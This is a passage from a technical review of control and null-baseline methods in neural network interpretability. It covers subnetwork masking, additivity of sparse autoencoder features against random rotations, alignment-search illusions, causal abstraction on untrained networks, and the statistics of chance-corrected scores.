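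Lepori and colleagues also measured how much the masks in that network overlap, as the number of weights that two masks share divided by the number that either keeps. Between the two conditions, the overlap was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 and 0.32 in the last two layers. They take this low overlap as support for separate parts. But if two unrelated masks keep shares $a$ and $b$ of the weights, their expected overlap is about

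$$\frac{ab}{a+b-ab},$$

which is 0.11 for shares of 27% and 15%. The published figures use only weights on which all three masks for a condition agree, which lowers the chance value further. Unless the shares vary greatly between layers, the overlap in the convolutional layers is about what chance would give, and in the last two it is probably higher.

### Controls that can do the task

Giving the random networks their own search over settings would match the selection step but would not fix the control. A random network almost certainly can't solve the full task, so removing a subnetwork can't lower its accuracy much. A random ResNet50 would probably score at chance on both tests under every setting, which would leave no basis for selecting one. A better null would be a network that has high accuracy on both test sets but no separate parts for the two conditions.

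The easiest improvement is to keep the trained network and change only the mask. One could remove as many random weights as the learned subnetwork contains, from the same layers, and repeat this a few hundred times. If random removals also hurt performance on "inside" more than on "contact", the network is merely more fragile on "inside". To match how the learned subnetwork was selected, each repeat would apply random removals at all 24 settings and keep the most selective one.

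A trained mask might still be able to separate almost any two groups of cases. Testing this requires a network trained on a rule that does not divide into the proposed parts. The rule "inside or contact but not both" is a poor choice because a network may still detect the two properties separately before combining them.

An arbitrary table would work better. Eight colours and eight shapes give 64 kinds of object, and a random draw could decide which kinds follow the rule. The experimenter would then split the rule-breaking kinds at random into groups A and B, and treat "detect group A" and "detect group B" as the two subtasks. The network can learn this table and recognize new images of each kind, but no property unites group A. The experimenter would search for masks in the same way, with the same 90% threshold and number of training images.

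If removal were as selective for the arbitrary groups A and B as it is for "inside" and "number", the original result would show only that different cases depend on different weights, which could also be true of a network that memorizes whole objects. If removal were much less selective for A and B, the evidence for parts would be considerably stronger.

### Later searches for subnetworks

Composition also requires reuse, which the experiment doesn't test. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the evidence on modularity mixed, partly because Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that networks did not reuse most subnetworks across tasks.

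Later work has extended the search but has not settled the problem of controls. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) looks for a subnetwork that handles new combinations correctly, and trains the mask on those same combinations. The study assumes that a mask learns little of the task by itself. The results with random weights cast doubt on this, so the search should also be run on an untrained copy of the network.

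In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested whether continuous sparsification, applied to activations instead of weights, can find parts that are known to exist. They used transformers compiled from short programs, so they knew which neurons were relevant. The method recovered all of them. This test doesn't measure how often the method identifies parts that don't exist.

A formal definition doesn't remove the need for a null either. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) require the components together to reproduce the original classifier's answers near its decision boundaries, where small changes to the input can change the class. Copies of the whole network would meet this condition, so they also limit the components' size and overlap. But small masks overlap little by chance, so their overlap still needs to be compared with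 that of random masks.

The sparse networks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, October 2026) show how easily selectivity can come from the design. The networks learned five arithmetic rules at once, with seven output units for each rule. Shi and colleagues zeroed one weight at a time, measured the effect on each rule's output, and kept the quarter of each layer's weights that mattered most for a given rule. Each subnetwork preserved performance on its own rule and did worse on the others.

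A weight leading to the output units of one rule has no effect on the outputs of another, so its score for the other rule is exactly zero and the mask removes it. Each rule's subnetwork therefore disconnects the outputs of the other four rules, which become constant. This would happen even in a network with random weights. A fairer test would mask only the hidden layers and leave all output weights in place.

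Shi and colleagues also use a modularity score that is 1 when each selected weight matters for only one rule and 0 when it matters equally for all five. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a sparsity penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. But if five masks each keep a random quarter of the weights, and all selected weights are equally important, the expected score is 0.51. If each mask keeps a random 1%, the expected score is 0.98, because small random masks share few weights. In the sparsest network, the subnetwork for the fifth rule had about 1% of the weights, so the score could rise with sparsity even if the rules used unrelated sets of weights.

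In one experiment, they passed the output of the addition subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork and computed $a(a+b)$ without further training. With enough sparsity, this worked as well as the full network's output for $a(a+b)$. But one could also run the unmasked network twice, feeding its addition output back in and reading its multiplication output the second time. Unless the subnetworks do better than this, the experiment shows only that the network can use its own outputs as inputs, which doesn't require separate parts inside it. Shi and colleagues report no control with random masks or untrained networks.

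*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) also reports no untrained-network control. Each of its small networks draws one image, such as a skull, from pixel coordinates. Do, Shah and colleagues pruned each network by repeatedly removing units that behaved like others in the same layer, then changed the remaining weights one at a time. Their compositional score is the share of weights that can change while a vision-language model still recognizes the object in the image.

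Their method scored 0.05 to 0.28, depending on the image and the training algorithm. Three other pruning methods scored 0, and networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked, scored 0.57 to 0.86. These comparisons rank the methods but don't show what a score means. A weight with no effect on the image would count as compositional. Under the published instructions, the vision-language model judges whether the image has changed meaningfully, so "yes" means the opposite of what the definition requires, which adds to the uncertainty.

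A second experiment in the same study shows what an untrained baseline could reveal. Networks received three on-off values and had to draw the sum of the corresponding stripe patterns. Do and colleagues scored each unit in the first hidden layer by how concentrated its correlations were on one of the three values, from 0 (equal for all) to 1 (one value only). They called a network compositional if its average score exceeded 0.6. The share of such networks peaked at six units per layer and fell in wider networks.

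Random weights come close to the 0.6 threshold. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected average is 0.55 before the ReLU. Chance variation would put about three in ten untrained layers above 0.6 if they had six units, but only about one in 40 if they had 96. Chance alone would therefore make wider networks look less compositional. The ReLU changes these figures, so one would have to score untrained networks to know how much of the decline is due to chance.

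All these methods can also miss parts that exist. A mask can only keep or remove individual weights, but a network may spread each subtask over all its neurons while keeping the subtasks in separate directions of its activation space. Saha and colleagues found such a case in recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, assigning neurons to one task or the other gave a double dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment gave 0.08. Allowing rotations of the activation space raised the score to 0.37, and more general linear maps raised it to 0.47. A failed search for subnetworks is therefore weak evidence against parts. But each added option also gives the search more freedom, so the score expected without separate parts may rise too.

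## Do experiments that alter activations need controls too?

Removing a subnetwork gave better evidence than finding one, because removal tests what the network relies on. Researchers can run the same kind of test by changing activations instead of weights. The standard method is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains using a model that completes sentences about where landmarks are. Researchers save a component's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark and later layers use it.

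Experiments that alter activations seem to avoid the problems of probes and fitted scores. The experimenter trains no extra model that could memorize the answer, and the outcome depends on what the network does with the altered activation.

Altering activations can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property of interest. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measures how much worse its word predictions become. Removing anything may make them worse, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares targeted removal with random projections. In two of three cases, the random projections did more damage than the older removal method, INLP. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed the same test.

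### Do the effects of features add up?

Ma and colleagues use alterations to ask about compositionality. If we know how each feature of a sparse autoencoder affects a model's behaviour, can we predict the effect of several features by adding? For each prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Take the 16 most active features at one layer. Each adds a vector to the activation, its strength times its direction.
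2. Choose a random subset $S$ to keep, including each feature with probability ½, and subtract the contributions of the others. Everything else in the activation stays, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record one number $g(S)$, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets, fit a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of them, and test it on the other 128.

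The first-order SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i\big)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\, g(S)}.$$

This is one minus the additive R² on a grid of 16 properties, each either "kept" or "removed", with behaviours in the cells instead of representations. The grid has 65,536 cells, so the chance R² is only 0.0002 and the number of parameters can't explain a good fit.

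With two features, SAR₁ equals $\Delta^2/(16\operatorname{Var} g)$, where $\Delta$ is the response with both features, minus the two single-feature responses, plus the response with neither.

| Neither kept | First only | Second only | Both | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, neither feature has any effect without the other, yet a sum still explains two thirds of the variation. A residual well below 1 can therefore occur even when the features interact strongly.

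Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun. Over 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so sums explained 92% to 98% of the variation.

Their affine control checks the zero point of this scale. It replaces the model's remaining layers with a linear readout of the altered activation, which makes the effects exactly additive. SAR₁ must then be zero, and the largest median they measured was about $10^{-13}$. They also recovered the known residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in artificial responses. The positive residuals in real models therefore reflect nonlinear computation, not an error in the procedure.

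The affine control also shows that if the later layers are linear, any division of the activation into parts gives a residual of zero, even if the parts are meaningless. A low SAR₁ may therefore mean only that the rest of the model responds almost linearly to changes of this size. Halving the removed contributions lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, which is consistent with this explanation.

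### Rotating the features

The rotation control addresses this weakness by changing the parts and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the 16 contributions are the columns of a matrix $D$, the control replaces $D$ with $DQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix that maps the all-ones vector to itself. The new columns span the same subspace because $Q$ is invertible, and they have the same sum because $DQ\mathbf{1} = D\mathbf{1}$.

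Two features allow only the original pair or a swap, so the smallest useful example has three. One such rotation replaces the first contribution by

$$\delta_1' = -\tfrac13\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3,$$

and the other two by the same formula with the roles exchanged. Each new part mixes all three features, but together they still add up to $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3$. The rotation also preserves the mean and covariance of the altered activations, since the covariance is $\tfrac14 DD^\top$ and $DQQ^\top D^\top = DD^\top$. On average, the rotated alterations are therefore as large as the original ones.

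Ma and colleagues compared the learned features with eight random rotations on each of 100 prompts per setting. The learned features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings, but by very different margins:

| Setting | Learned features | Rotations | Prompts where learned features beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
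| Llama, pronouns | 0.109 | 0.149 | 87% |
| Gemma, who receives an object | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

The last row is effectively a tie, since 54 prompts out of 100 is well within chance. Even the rotations had residuals of only 0.024 to 0.178, so sums of arbitrary parts explained at least 82% of the variation. The evidence for the learned features is therefore the gap between the two columns, not the high share their sums explain.

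From the earliest to the latest layer tested, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine comparisons for the learned features and in eight of nine for the rotations, so the fall does not by itself show that features become more compositional with depth. Later layers leave less computation between the alteration and the output, which gives any parts fewer opportunities to interact. The learned features still had lower residuals than the rotations in all 33 comparisons at matched layers.

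Ma and colleagues also tested interactions between pairs of features. Adding all 120 pairs to the 16 single-feature effects improved the predicted ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 settings. To check that this wasn't due to the extra parameters, they replaced the pairs with 120 random three-feature interactions, which did worse than the pairs in all 18 settings.

That test was easy to pass, because the models with third-order terms also ordered the subsets worse than the plain sum did in every setting. Their extra terms mostly fitted noise. The pairwise model's improvement over the plain sum on held-out subsets is therefore the stronger evidence that pairs matter.

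Even if the effects of removing features are almost additive, the effects of adding them may not be. Ma and colleagues measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions, which change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. A sum of the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. The rotation control can't be applied here in the same form because each direction belongs to a different layer.

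### What rotations leave untested

The learned features could beat rotations because of the sizes of their contributions, regardless of what the features mean. If one of three contributions is large and the other two are negligible, removing subsets only switches a single large vector on or off. The response then takes only two values, which a sum can fit exactly, however nonlinear the model is.

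The rotation above splits that vector into parts of −⅓, ⅔ and ⅔ of its length. Depending on the subset, the remaining length now ranges from −⅓ to 4⁄3 of the original, which extends beyond the earlier range, and the model's nonlinearity appears as interaction. If the response is the square of the remaining length, SAR₁ is 0 for the original parts and 0.23 for the rotated ones. Since features often differ greatly in strength, this effect could explain part of the gap. A control that kept the lengths of the 16 contributions but randomized their directions would help measure how much of the gap it explains.

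Comparing an autoencoder's features with their rotations can't show whether the advantage comes from the language model's training, because both divide the same trained activations. Autoencoders trained on random transformers can also find describable features, so one should train an autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model and repeat the comparison. If this autoencoder's features beat their rotations by a similar margin, the result would reflect sparse coding and the input data more than anything the model had learned. SAR₁ can be calculated even if the untrained model can't do the task, because it needs only a numerical output.

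### Searching for a direction that works

Ma and colleagues took their features from autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations, not to produce large effects on behaviour. Other methods search for an alteration that has the desired effect, and this search, like a probe, can memorize data or create structure that the network lacks.

The simplest version patches a single direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for two inputs and $v$ is a vector of length one, the patch gives

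$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search trains $v$ so that the model gives the answer for $A$ when it processes $B$. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes the general form, which learns several perpendicular directions at once.

Makelov and colleagues show how such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first distinguishes the inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. So $h_A = (1,0)$ and $h_B = (-1,0)$. Patching the first coordinate has no effect on the output, and patching the second changes nothing at all. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

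$$h_B' = (-1,0) + \sqrt2\,v = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now active, although neither input activated it, and the output changes. Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a part of a language model that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet their definition of an illusion. A direction that the model uses may have a component that later layers ignore, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the effect is artificial.

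The search can even produce arbitrary behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested several ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks and adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alterations. Each method also had to make the model follow an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. These are the results for Pythia with one billion parameters:

| Method of finding the direction | Effect on the answer (log odds) | Effect adjusted for the arbitrary task |
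|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Alignment search had by far the largest effect before the adjustment, but the linear probe overtook it afterward. The same reversal occurred in the six largest of the nine models. The control has to include the search. Comparison with a random direction would have missed the problem, because a random direction is chosen without a search.

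### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

A more ambitious search tries to show that a network implements a whole algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a task with two pairs of vectors. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A candidate algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The test aligns these intermediate results with activations:

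1. Apply an invertible alignment map $\phi$ to a layer's activations, and assign some of the new coordinates to the variable "the first pair matches".
2. Run the network on two inputs, replace the assigned coordinates of one by those of the other, undo $\phi$ and let the network finish.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the answers.
4. Train $\phi$ to make the answers agree, then measure the rate of agreement on test inputs.

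If both pairs match in the first input but the first pair doesn't match in the second input, the replacement should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

With no restriction on $\phi$, this test is as uninformative as TRE with an unrestricted composition function. If every input has a different activation, $\phi$ can identify both inputs from their coordinates. It can then map each combination of coordinates to any activation that produces the required answer, so it works as a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that solves the task, some $\phi$ gives perfect agreement. Their proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, no two inputs share an activation, every answer is reachable from every layer, and the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables.

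The last assumption is necessary because $\phi$ does not affect unaltered runs. The measured agreement covers altered runs, so it can be high even when the network fails the task. In small networks with random weights, agreement exceeded 80%.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm's only variable was the order of the names. With flexible maps, agreement was perfect for randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After training, only the two larger models could do the task.

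Sutter and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose algorithm they knew. They took two algorithms that compute the same logical formula through different intermediate results, and trained each network to store the intermediate results of one of them. With maps restricted to rotations, the correct algorithm reached perfect agreement and the wrong one reached only about 65% to 75%. With flexible maps, the difference almost vanished. This is good evidence that the restriction matters, at least when the network stores its intermediate results in a form that rotations can find.

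### Linear maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under linear maps followed the model's performance during training, while a flexible map gave almost perfect agreement from the start. But some networks may store variables nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues concede that they have no formal argument for preferring the linear result. Agreement under linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

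Another response is to require the alignment to work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that unrestricted maps make implementation trivial, but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. For example, if a child uses a general rule for sameness to compare shapes and faces, that rule should also work for arrows.

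An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. Their original test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, even flexible maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, flexible maps still gave perfect agreement and linear maps did reasonably well. The earlier success on random weights therefore probably depended on memorized names.

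Even an intervention that uses a linear map and works on held-out sentences can be an artifact. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps to make a subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. A rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates had strong effects on held-out sentences in a Pythia model. The map linked a direction that separates men from women to one that changes verb number. Both directions work on new sentences, so their artificial combination does too.

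Researchers used the same kind of map to find a variable for carrying the one in Llama's two-digit addition, which looks much more plausible. To test whether addition depended on it, they removed the two-dimensional plane the map had identified. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. They conclude that the plane can control the answer but isn't necessary for addition.

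The drop was small, but it was about two and a half times the reported spread among random planes (0.13 points), so the plane may play a minor part. Other parts of the model may also compensate for its removal. A random plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually contains very little of the variation in activations, so planes that contain as much variation as the tested plane would make a fairer comparison.

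## Which control should be used for which claim?

A control supports claims only about the ingredient it removes. Most misuse comes from running one control and then making a claim that needs a different one.

| Control | What it keeps | What it breaks | Claim it can support | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors or messages | Items, labels and measurement | Everything the network contributes | The score exceeds what a flexible fit gives | Real vectors vary in fewer directions |
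| Shuffled labels | Vectors, and which labels occur together | Link between vectors and labels | The vectors are related to the labels somehow | One strong property is enough to pass |
| Restricted shuffle | Also one rival explanation | The rest of the link | The relation goes beyond that rival | Another rival remains |
| Wrong structure | Vectors and part of the analysis | The proposed way of dividing the whole | This analysis fits better than that one | The wrong analysis never had a chance |
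| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs and measurement | Learned weights | Training added the structure | Mismatched weights, or only one random draw |
| Raw inputs | Data and labels | The network | The network improves on the input format | Inputs can be additive without identifying parts |
| Arbitrary labels | Vectors and probe | Any rule behind the labels | The probe did not just memorize | Labels test memory for parts when wholes matter, or the reverse |
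| Held-out combinations | Familiar parts | Access to the tested whole | Fitted parts predict new wholes | Surface features carry over to the new wholes |
| Random removal of weights | Network and amount removed | Choice of weights | These weights matter specially for a subtask | The random choice skips the search |
| Rotated features | Subspace and total contribution | Individual directions | These directions matter beyond their subspace | Rotation also changes the lengths |
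| Frozen random parts in the measuring tool | Network and the rest of the tool | What those parts would learn | The score depends on what the tool learned | The trainable parts compensate |
| System with known parts | Measuring tool | Doubt about the right answer | The tool finds parts that exist | The known parts are too simple |

Researchers can apply controls to the measuring tool as well as to the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but kept part of each sparse autoencoder at or near its random starting values. One version never learned its feature directions, and another never learned which inputs activate each feature. A third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

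These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On targeted edits of the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Such scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. The third version is less random than it sounds, though, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of each direction's squared length free to be learned.

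Korznikov and colleagues also built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### Four systems on a 6×6 grid

Six colours and six shapes make 36 items. Four systems represent them:

- The random system gives every item its own random vector of 100 numbers.
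- The additive system draws a random vector for each colour and each shape, and adds the two.
- The offset system takes the random system's vectors and adds the same long vector to all of them, ten times the length of each original.
- The trained network has an R² of 0.65, and an untrained twin with the same architecture has 0.40. Both figures are invented for illustration.

The chance-corrected score in the table is

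$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{null}}{1 - \text{null}},$$

with the shuffled average of 10/35, or 0.29, as the null.

| | Random | Additive | Offset | Trained network | Untrained twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average R², shuffled labels | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Chance-corrected score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Held-out R² | −0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
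| R² without training | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The random and offset systems fail the label-shuffling control because they score no better with real labels than with shuffled ones. The additive system and the trained network pass. Of the additive system's roughly $4 \times 10^{41}$ possible shuffles, only about a million also reach an R² of 1, and those only rename the colours and shapes or exchange the two properties. The twin passes if its vectors vary about equally in ten directions, because shuffled scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.03, which puts its score of 0.40 four standard deviations above their average.

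Comparison with an untrained version leads to a different conclusion about the additive system. Its structure is perfect, but training did not produce it, because the system was never trained and a new draw of random vectors would also score 1. For the trained network, the gap between its score of 0.65 and the untrained score of 0.40 is evidence that training added structure.

Held-out prediction separates the trained network from its twin more sharply. On this grid, leaving a combination out of the fit multiplies the error of the additive prediction by 36/25 and the error of guessing the mean by 36/35. The held-out score compares squared errors, so it equals $1 - 1.96(1 - R^2)$, which is positive only if R² exceeds 0.49. The twin has some additive structure, but an additive fit predicts its held-out combinations worse than the mean does.

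To build a wrong-structure control, we can number the colours and shapes from 0 to 5, keep the colour labels, and replace each shape label with the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around after 5. In the additive system, colour accounts for about half the variation and the new property explains none of the rest, so the wrong analysis gets an R² of about 0.50. Its chance-corrected score is 0.30, far above the score for shuffled labels, so we can see the mistake only by comparing it with the right analysis, which scores 1. In the random system, both analyses get an R² of 0.29.

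Arbitrary labels also separate these systems. A linear probe can fit every yes-or-no labelling of the 36 vectors in the random or offset system, so its success on real colours there is uninformative unless it is tested on new combinations. In the additive system, it can fit at most one in 3,000 labellings.

Raw cosine would be misleading for the offset system, whose additive predictions have a cosine of about 0.997 with the true vectors, compared with 0.55 for the random system. Subtracting the mean brings both to about 0.53, which is above zero because the fit still has ten free parameters.

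None of the controls so far can show whether any of these systems uses its additive structure, because the controls all work on recorded vectors. Rotating the whole space wouldn't help either, because it preserves every distance and so leaves R² unchanged. The rotation control is informative only for measurements that depend on particular directions.

### What to subtract, and what to divide by

When the shuffled average is the null, the chance-corrected score is the adjusted R². *Studying beta diversity* (Legendre, 2008) traces it to Ezekiel in 1930 and describes its use in ecology, where the "vector" for each site is a list of species counts. Ecologists read negative values as zero. This is harmless for a single result but not for an average over many networks, because the random system's corrected scores scatter around zero and replacing the negative ones would make the average positive.

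Ecologists also have a method for incomplete grids, where colour and shape can be correlated. If most red items are circles, both labels explain some of the same variation. To isolate the part that only colour explains, Legendre subtracts the adjusted R² for shape alone from the adjusted R² for colour and shape together.

The formula for the null applies only to ordinary least-squares R². Some other scores have their own correction formulas, and *Devil in the details*, a paper on statistical methods in ecology, describes one for a generalized R². When no formula exists, researchers can estimate the null by reshuffling, but the corrected value then varies from one set of shuffles to the next. The null can also differ greatly between measures of the same thing. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares a trained image network, GoogLeNet, with a randomly initialized copy. Debiased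 linear CKA gives a similarity of 0.05 and Bures similarity gives 0.38, so a score of 0.4 would be far above the null for CKA but only slightly above it for Bures similarity.

The same formula works with the untrained score as the null. For the trained network it gives (0.65 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.42, so training achieved 42% of the possible improvement. Correcting both scores for chance first makes no difference, since (0.51 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) is also 0.42. The ratio becomes unstable when the untrained score is already high. If the untrained network scored 0.95, a change in the trained score from 0.97 to 0.98 would raise the ratio from 0.40 to 0.60. It is safer to report both raw scores next to any ratio.

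Ratios can even reverse a comparison. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that removes an autoencoder's features and measures how much this worsens a probe's performance. A random transformer scored higher than a trained one, but the score is relative to each model's original probe accuracy, which was much lower for the random model.

### Matching the null to the network

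The null should differ from the real measurement in one respect only. Five mismatches are common.

Suppose a network's vectors vary along a single direction and get an R² of 0.45 on the 6×6 grid. When the labels are shuffled, the R² of these vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 0.45 is only 1.6 standard deviations above the null mean. For random vectors that vary equally in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the same score looks 15 standard deviations too high. Shuffling avoids this error because it keeps the network's own vectors, and therefore the number of dimensions they vary in.

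Two untrained twins can have quite different scores if their random weights differ in scale. Many networks add each layer's output to its input. If the weights are small, the sum is almost the input itself, so an additive input stays additive. If they are large, the layer's random nonlinear output dominates the sum. Heap and colleagues therefore gave some of their random models the mean and variance of the trained weights.

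**Number of items.** Researchers sometimes drop the items that a trained network gets wrong. If 20 of the 36 items remain and still cover every colour and shape, the null can rise from 0.29 to 0.53 (10/19). Researchers also have to score the untrained twin on the same 20 items.

Probes, autoencoders and masks need the same data, training steps and regularization in the experimental and control conditions. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, reports that two of its comparisons between real and scrambled labels did not meet this requirement. The training schedules also differed in one, and the settings of the final classifier also differed in the other, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels.

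**Choice of settings.** If a result is the best score from 12 layers, the null must also be the best score from 12 layers. If shuffled scores in each layer average 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 12 independent layers averages about 0.33. To correct for this, one can apply each shuffle to all the layers, record the highest score, and compare the real maximum with those maxima. Alternatively, one can choose the layer in advance, as *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does for its main results on how well language models predict brain responses.

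### Several seeds, and the size of an effect

A single untrained twin doesn't show how much untrained scores vary with the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights. If 20 twins averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the trained network's score of 0.65 would be more than 12 standard deviations above their mean. If the standard deviation were 0.15, it would be less than two above. Nalagatla and colleagues used a single seed for their untrained models, so it is unclear whether Mistral's 11 apparent concepts were typical of that architecture or unusually high because of the seed.

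A claim about training in general also requires training with several seeds. Shuffling one network's labels ten thousand times gives a precise result for that network only. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* limits its inference across seeds to repeated training runs of the same design. It would need separate data for each participant and sentence to generalize to new people and new sentences.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the spread of the null distribution, so even a small effect can be significant if the spread is small enough. The untrained twin on the 6×6 grid scores four standard deviations above shuffled labels, but it still predicts a new combination less accurately than the mean does. In brain imaging, *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing the estimated effects and including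 results below the significance threshold. It illustrates why with four very different patterns of brain activity that look identical once everything below the threshold is hidden.

### What the dead salmon has to do with it

The dead salmon's "significant" brain activity came from running many tests without correcting for their number. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* tested each small volume of the scan separately for a difference between when the salmon was shown photographs and when it was at rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. A typical scan has 130,000 such volumes, so about 130 would pass by chance. The analysis found a cluster of apparent activity in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both disappeared after correction for the number of tests, even at relaxed thresholds.

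In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues run an entire interpretability analysis on a neural network known to lack the relevant mechanism, and check whether the analysis still returns an explanation. They do this for three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each.

In the first task, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's averaged word representations. Accuracy was well above chance at every layer but never significantly different from that of the randomized networks, although the gap grew in later layers. This is probably again because a random BERT roughly averages random word vectors, and a review's words reveal much of its sentiment. In the second task, part-of-speech probes beat the randomized networks only in the middle layers.

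The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia with 160 million parameters. This time the null kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and adding the random layers reduced it to 0.38. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones, but Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

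They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its word vectors. Showing that the layers added spatial structure requires comparing them with the word vectors themselves, not with random layers. A trained layer that merely passed on the word vectors' 0.45 would still beat the random layers' 0.38.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. For additive R², the question is which vector each of the 36 items has, the allowed explanations are sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, and the error is squared distance. Researchers should then report the remaining error, its uncertainty, the results for explicit nulls, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

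That last item covers a problem that no null can solve. Suppose two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the same on-off input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Deleting either unit leaves the behaviour intact, so the remaining unit seems to explain it alone. Both single-unit explanations would beat a random network, but neither describes the whole mechanism. Forcing either unit on while the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation with only the other unit can't predict. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts the result in both cases.

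### Objections to random nulls

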